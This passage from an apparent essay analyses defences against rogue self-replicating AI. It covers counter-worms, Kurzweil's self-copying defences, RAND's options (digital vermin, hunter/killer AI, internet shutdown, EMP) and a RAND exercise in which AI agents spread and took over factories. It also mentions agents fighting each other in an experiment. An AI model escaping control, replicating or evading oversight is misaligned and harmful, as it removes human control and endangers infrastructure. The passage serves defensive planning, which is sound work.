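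Defenders could do much better by starting from many machines. With 3,000 copies against 30, they would protect about 99%, but they would need to have those copies in place beforehand. Weaver and Ellis argue that owners who would agree to this should install patch-management software instead, which sends updates directly to every machine on its list without searching for them. That is good advice, but it would not have removed the delay at the Navy, because the Navy was holding back the patch to test it. A counter-worm avoids that delay only by installing patches that the machines' owners haven't tested.

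The assumption of equal speed may not hold for AI replicators. Weaver and Ellis assume it because attackers can copy any technique that makes a protective worm faster. But a replicator that has to carry a large AI model can't easily become as fast as a small program. If an AI replicator had 1,000 copies and doubled every two hours, a counter-worm that doubled every minute could outnumber it in about ten minutes. The counter-worm would still need a way into each machine, and an AI replicator that looks for a different flaw on each one could reach machines that the counter-worm could not.

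Machines that the replicator has already infected are harder to win back. Attackers often close the flaw they used, to stop others from taking over the machine, so the counter-worm would need to know another flaw. Releasing a counter-worm automatically is also risky. According to Weaver and Ellis, the best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day, and each could have released a counter-worm for no reason.

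### Kurzweil and Freitas on self-copying defences

In his earlier writing, Kurzweil took some comfort from how defences had developed in response to computer viruses. Kurzweil (2006) considered whether defences could develop in the same way against nanobots, hypothetical microscopic robots that could copy themselves using material from living things. He described a debate with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas about whether the defence would have to copy itself too.

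Freitas had proposed a non-replicating defence against dangerous nanobots. People would detect the nanobots, quickly design an antidote and manufacture it in large numbers. Kurzweil thought this would work at first, but that nanobots would eventually become too intelligent for any fixed defence. He expected that defenders would then need something that replicates, more like the body's immune system.

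Growth rates are another reason to want a defence that copies itself. Suppose nanobots double every hour, and a factory makes 1,000 antidotes an hour that each destroy one nanobot. The factory can shrink the outbreak only while there are fewer than about 1,000 nanobots. A single nanobot would multiply past that number in ten hours. A factory ten times larger would give defenders only about three more hours.

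A self-copying defence could get out of control, as Bill Joy warned. Kurzweil replied that people have autoimmune diseases but would not survive long without an immune system. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a newly designed defence would not have gone through the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that have weeded out harmful immune systems.

#### A replicator that spreads before it attacks

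In what Kurzweil called the real nightmare scenario, nanobots first spread unnoticed throughout the living world, using only one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms. Then, when triggered, they all start copying themselves where they are. He estimated that they could destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. Growing by a factor of a thousand trillion takes about 50 doublings, so each would have to take less than two minutes. Kurzweil was less worried about nanobots that destroy everything as they advance, because they would move slowly and people would see them coming.

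The machines are hypothetical, so the exact figure means little. But the scenario matters for the timing premise, because the replicator does nearly all its damage after it has finished spreading. Kurzweil accepted that it would be too late to start designing a defence at that point. The intense efforts he had predicted against lethal replicators would therefore help here only if people made them in advance.

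Kurzweil also recognised that preparing in advance creates a problem of trust. A self-copying defence that spreads quietly around the world looks just like the first stage of the attack it is meant to prevent. Other people would have to trust its makers' claim that it was harmless.

He was even more pessimistic about AI. He thought a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat, and that if a hostile system is more intelligent than people, "there is really not much you can do about it". The best he could suggest was to build a society with good values and hope that AI would share them, which he admitted was not foolproof. So even by his own account, his 2000 argument from computer viruses gives little reason to be confident about highly capable AI.

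### RAND's options for stopping a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines some emergency measures in more detail. It assumes that an AI has escaped human control, is spreading worldwide and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only measures that might work globally and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

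#### Digital vermin

Digital vermin would be programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into machines, including ones the AI already controlled, and change their own code fast enough to keep competing. Vermeer says the vermin should ideally have a kill switch, but notes that the AI might find it and use it against them.

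The idea is to introduce one pest to control another, which is how cane toads came to Australia. Even if the vermin worked, they would slow down the computers that hospitals and power companies need during the crisis. Releasing them would also put evolving replicators on the open internet, which both Boudry and Müller's team want to prevent. Vermeer considers the idea speculative and doubts that the vermin could keep up with a sufficiently capable AI.

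#### Hunter/killer AI

A hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to break into machines, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because an AI that has to obey restrictions might lose to one that doesn't.

The hunter would have one large advantage, since its owners could run it in data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices. This could matter a lot because even millions of household devices provide little computing power in total. Vermeer thinks such an advantage might make up for the restrictions. The main risks would be accidental damage to the machines the hunter entered and losing control of a second AI.

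#### Shutting down the internet

Cutting internet connections would make it harder for the AI to spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | What it would require | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the US | Set up routes through smaller networks |
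| Shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its main servers, nine of them based in the US | Use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and near-unanimous international agreement | Use private links and satellites |

Vermeer finds the second method the most practical, but it would need about a day to take full effect because many networks keep copies of the directory. It also wouldn't have stopped Code Red or Slammer, which generated numerical addresses at random and didn't use names.

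Any of these methods could disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. None would delete the AI from the machines it had infected, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet, which would also make it hard to download patches.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

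Even then, it is uncertain how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could instead wreck the power grid, which might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable, and that cutting power to particular data centres would be better where people know which ones to target.

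#### How much weight the verdicts deserve

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, although AI tools seem more promising than the others. The analysis is preliminary and based on reasoning, not experiments. The conclusion also depends partly on the scenario, in which the AI is clever enough to get around most obstacles. The self-copying agents tested so far are much less capable, and simpler measures might stop them. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating networks, and calls for governments to plan those with other countries before a crisis.

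### Finding out who is attacking

Defenders have to know what a hunter program should target before they release it. In 2025, RAND ran a crisis exercise four times in which participants, including current and former officials, played the president's national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

The exercise began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the country. Participants did not know who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a military conflict if it was China, and to work closely with China to stop the spread if it was a rogue AI, but they could not easily do both. They learned that AI agents were responsible only after a week of game time, and by then the agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

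RAND's designers chose the one-week delay, so the exercise did not measure how long identification would take. But a week is plausible, since even OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach only five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A replicator that doubled every two days would grow about elevenfold in a week. One that doubled every two hours would probably run out of suitable machines long before the week ended.

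Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. When they learned that the attacker was an AI, they wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Smith and colleagues report that many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

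### What AI hunters would need

Boudry proposes using "docile, well-aligned AIs to hunt down the baddies". This is more promising than releasing another simple worm, because an AI hunter could examine each machine and adjust its approach. But it would work only under certain conditions.

The hunters would have to be at least as capable as the feral AIs at the tasks that matter, such as finding hidden copies and patching the security flaws those copies exploit. This seems achievable if the feral AI runs on a small open-weight model and the defenders have a stronger one. It would be much harder if a company's best model escaped, since the defenders might have no stronger model to use against it. The defenders would also need to improve the hunters regularly to keep up with copies that evolved to evade them.

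Capable hunters must also do what their owners want. Hunters owned by different companies or governments might mistake one another for feral AIs and fight, much as the Claude agents with conflicting goals did in Anthropic's experiment.

Programs that hunt a replicator would need access to the affected machines too. Owners could install them in advance, but people who never update their TV boxes are unlikely to do so. Otherwise the hunters would have to break in, perhaps after the replicator had closed the flaw it used to get in. But they might not need to reach every machine if most copies depended on a few machines to run the model, as in the experiment by Guan and colleagues.

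Breaking in also requires legal authority. Weaver and Ellis note that infecting somebody else's computer is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the intention. A government could authorise hunters to act on machines within its borders, but other countries' laws would apply elsewhere. If a hunter did enough damage abroad, the country affected might treat it as an act of war.

The hunters would have to be ready before the outbreak. People would need to test them, decide who could release them and agree on what evidence would justify a release. Participants in the RAND exercise said the United States had neither the plans nor the capabilities to find compromised systems and shut them down on that scale. Governments could negotiate access to one another's networks in advance, but they would face Kurzweil's problem of trust, since an AI that can enter any computer to delete a replicator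 can also enter it to spy or attack.
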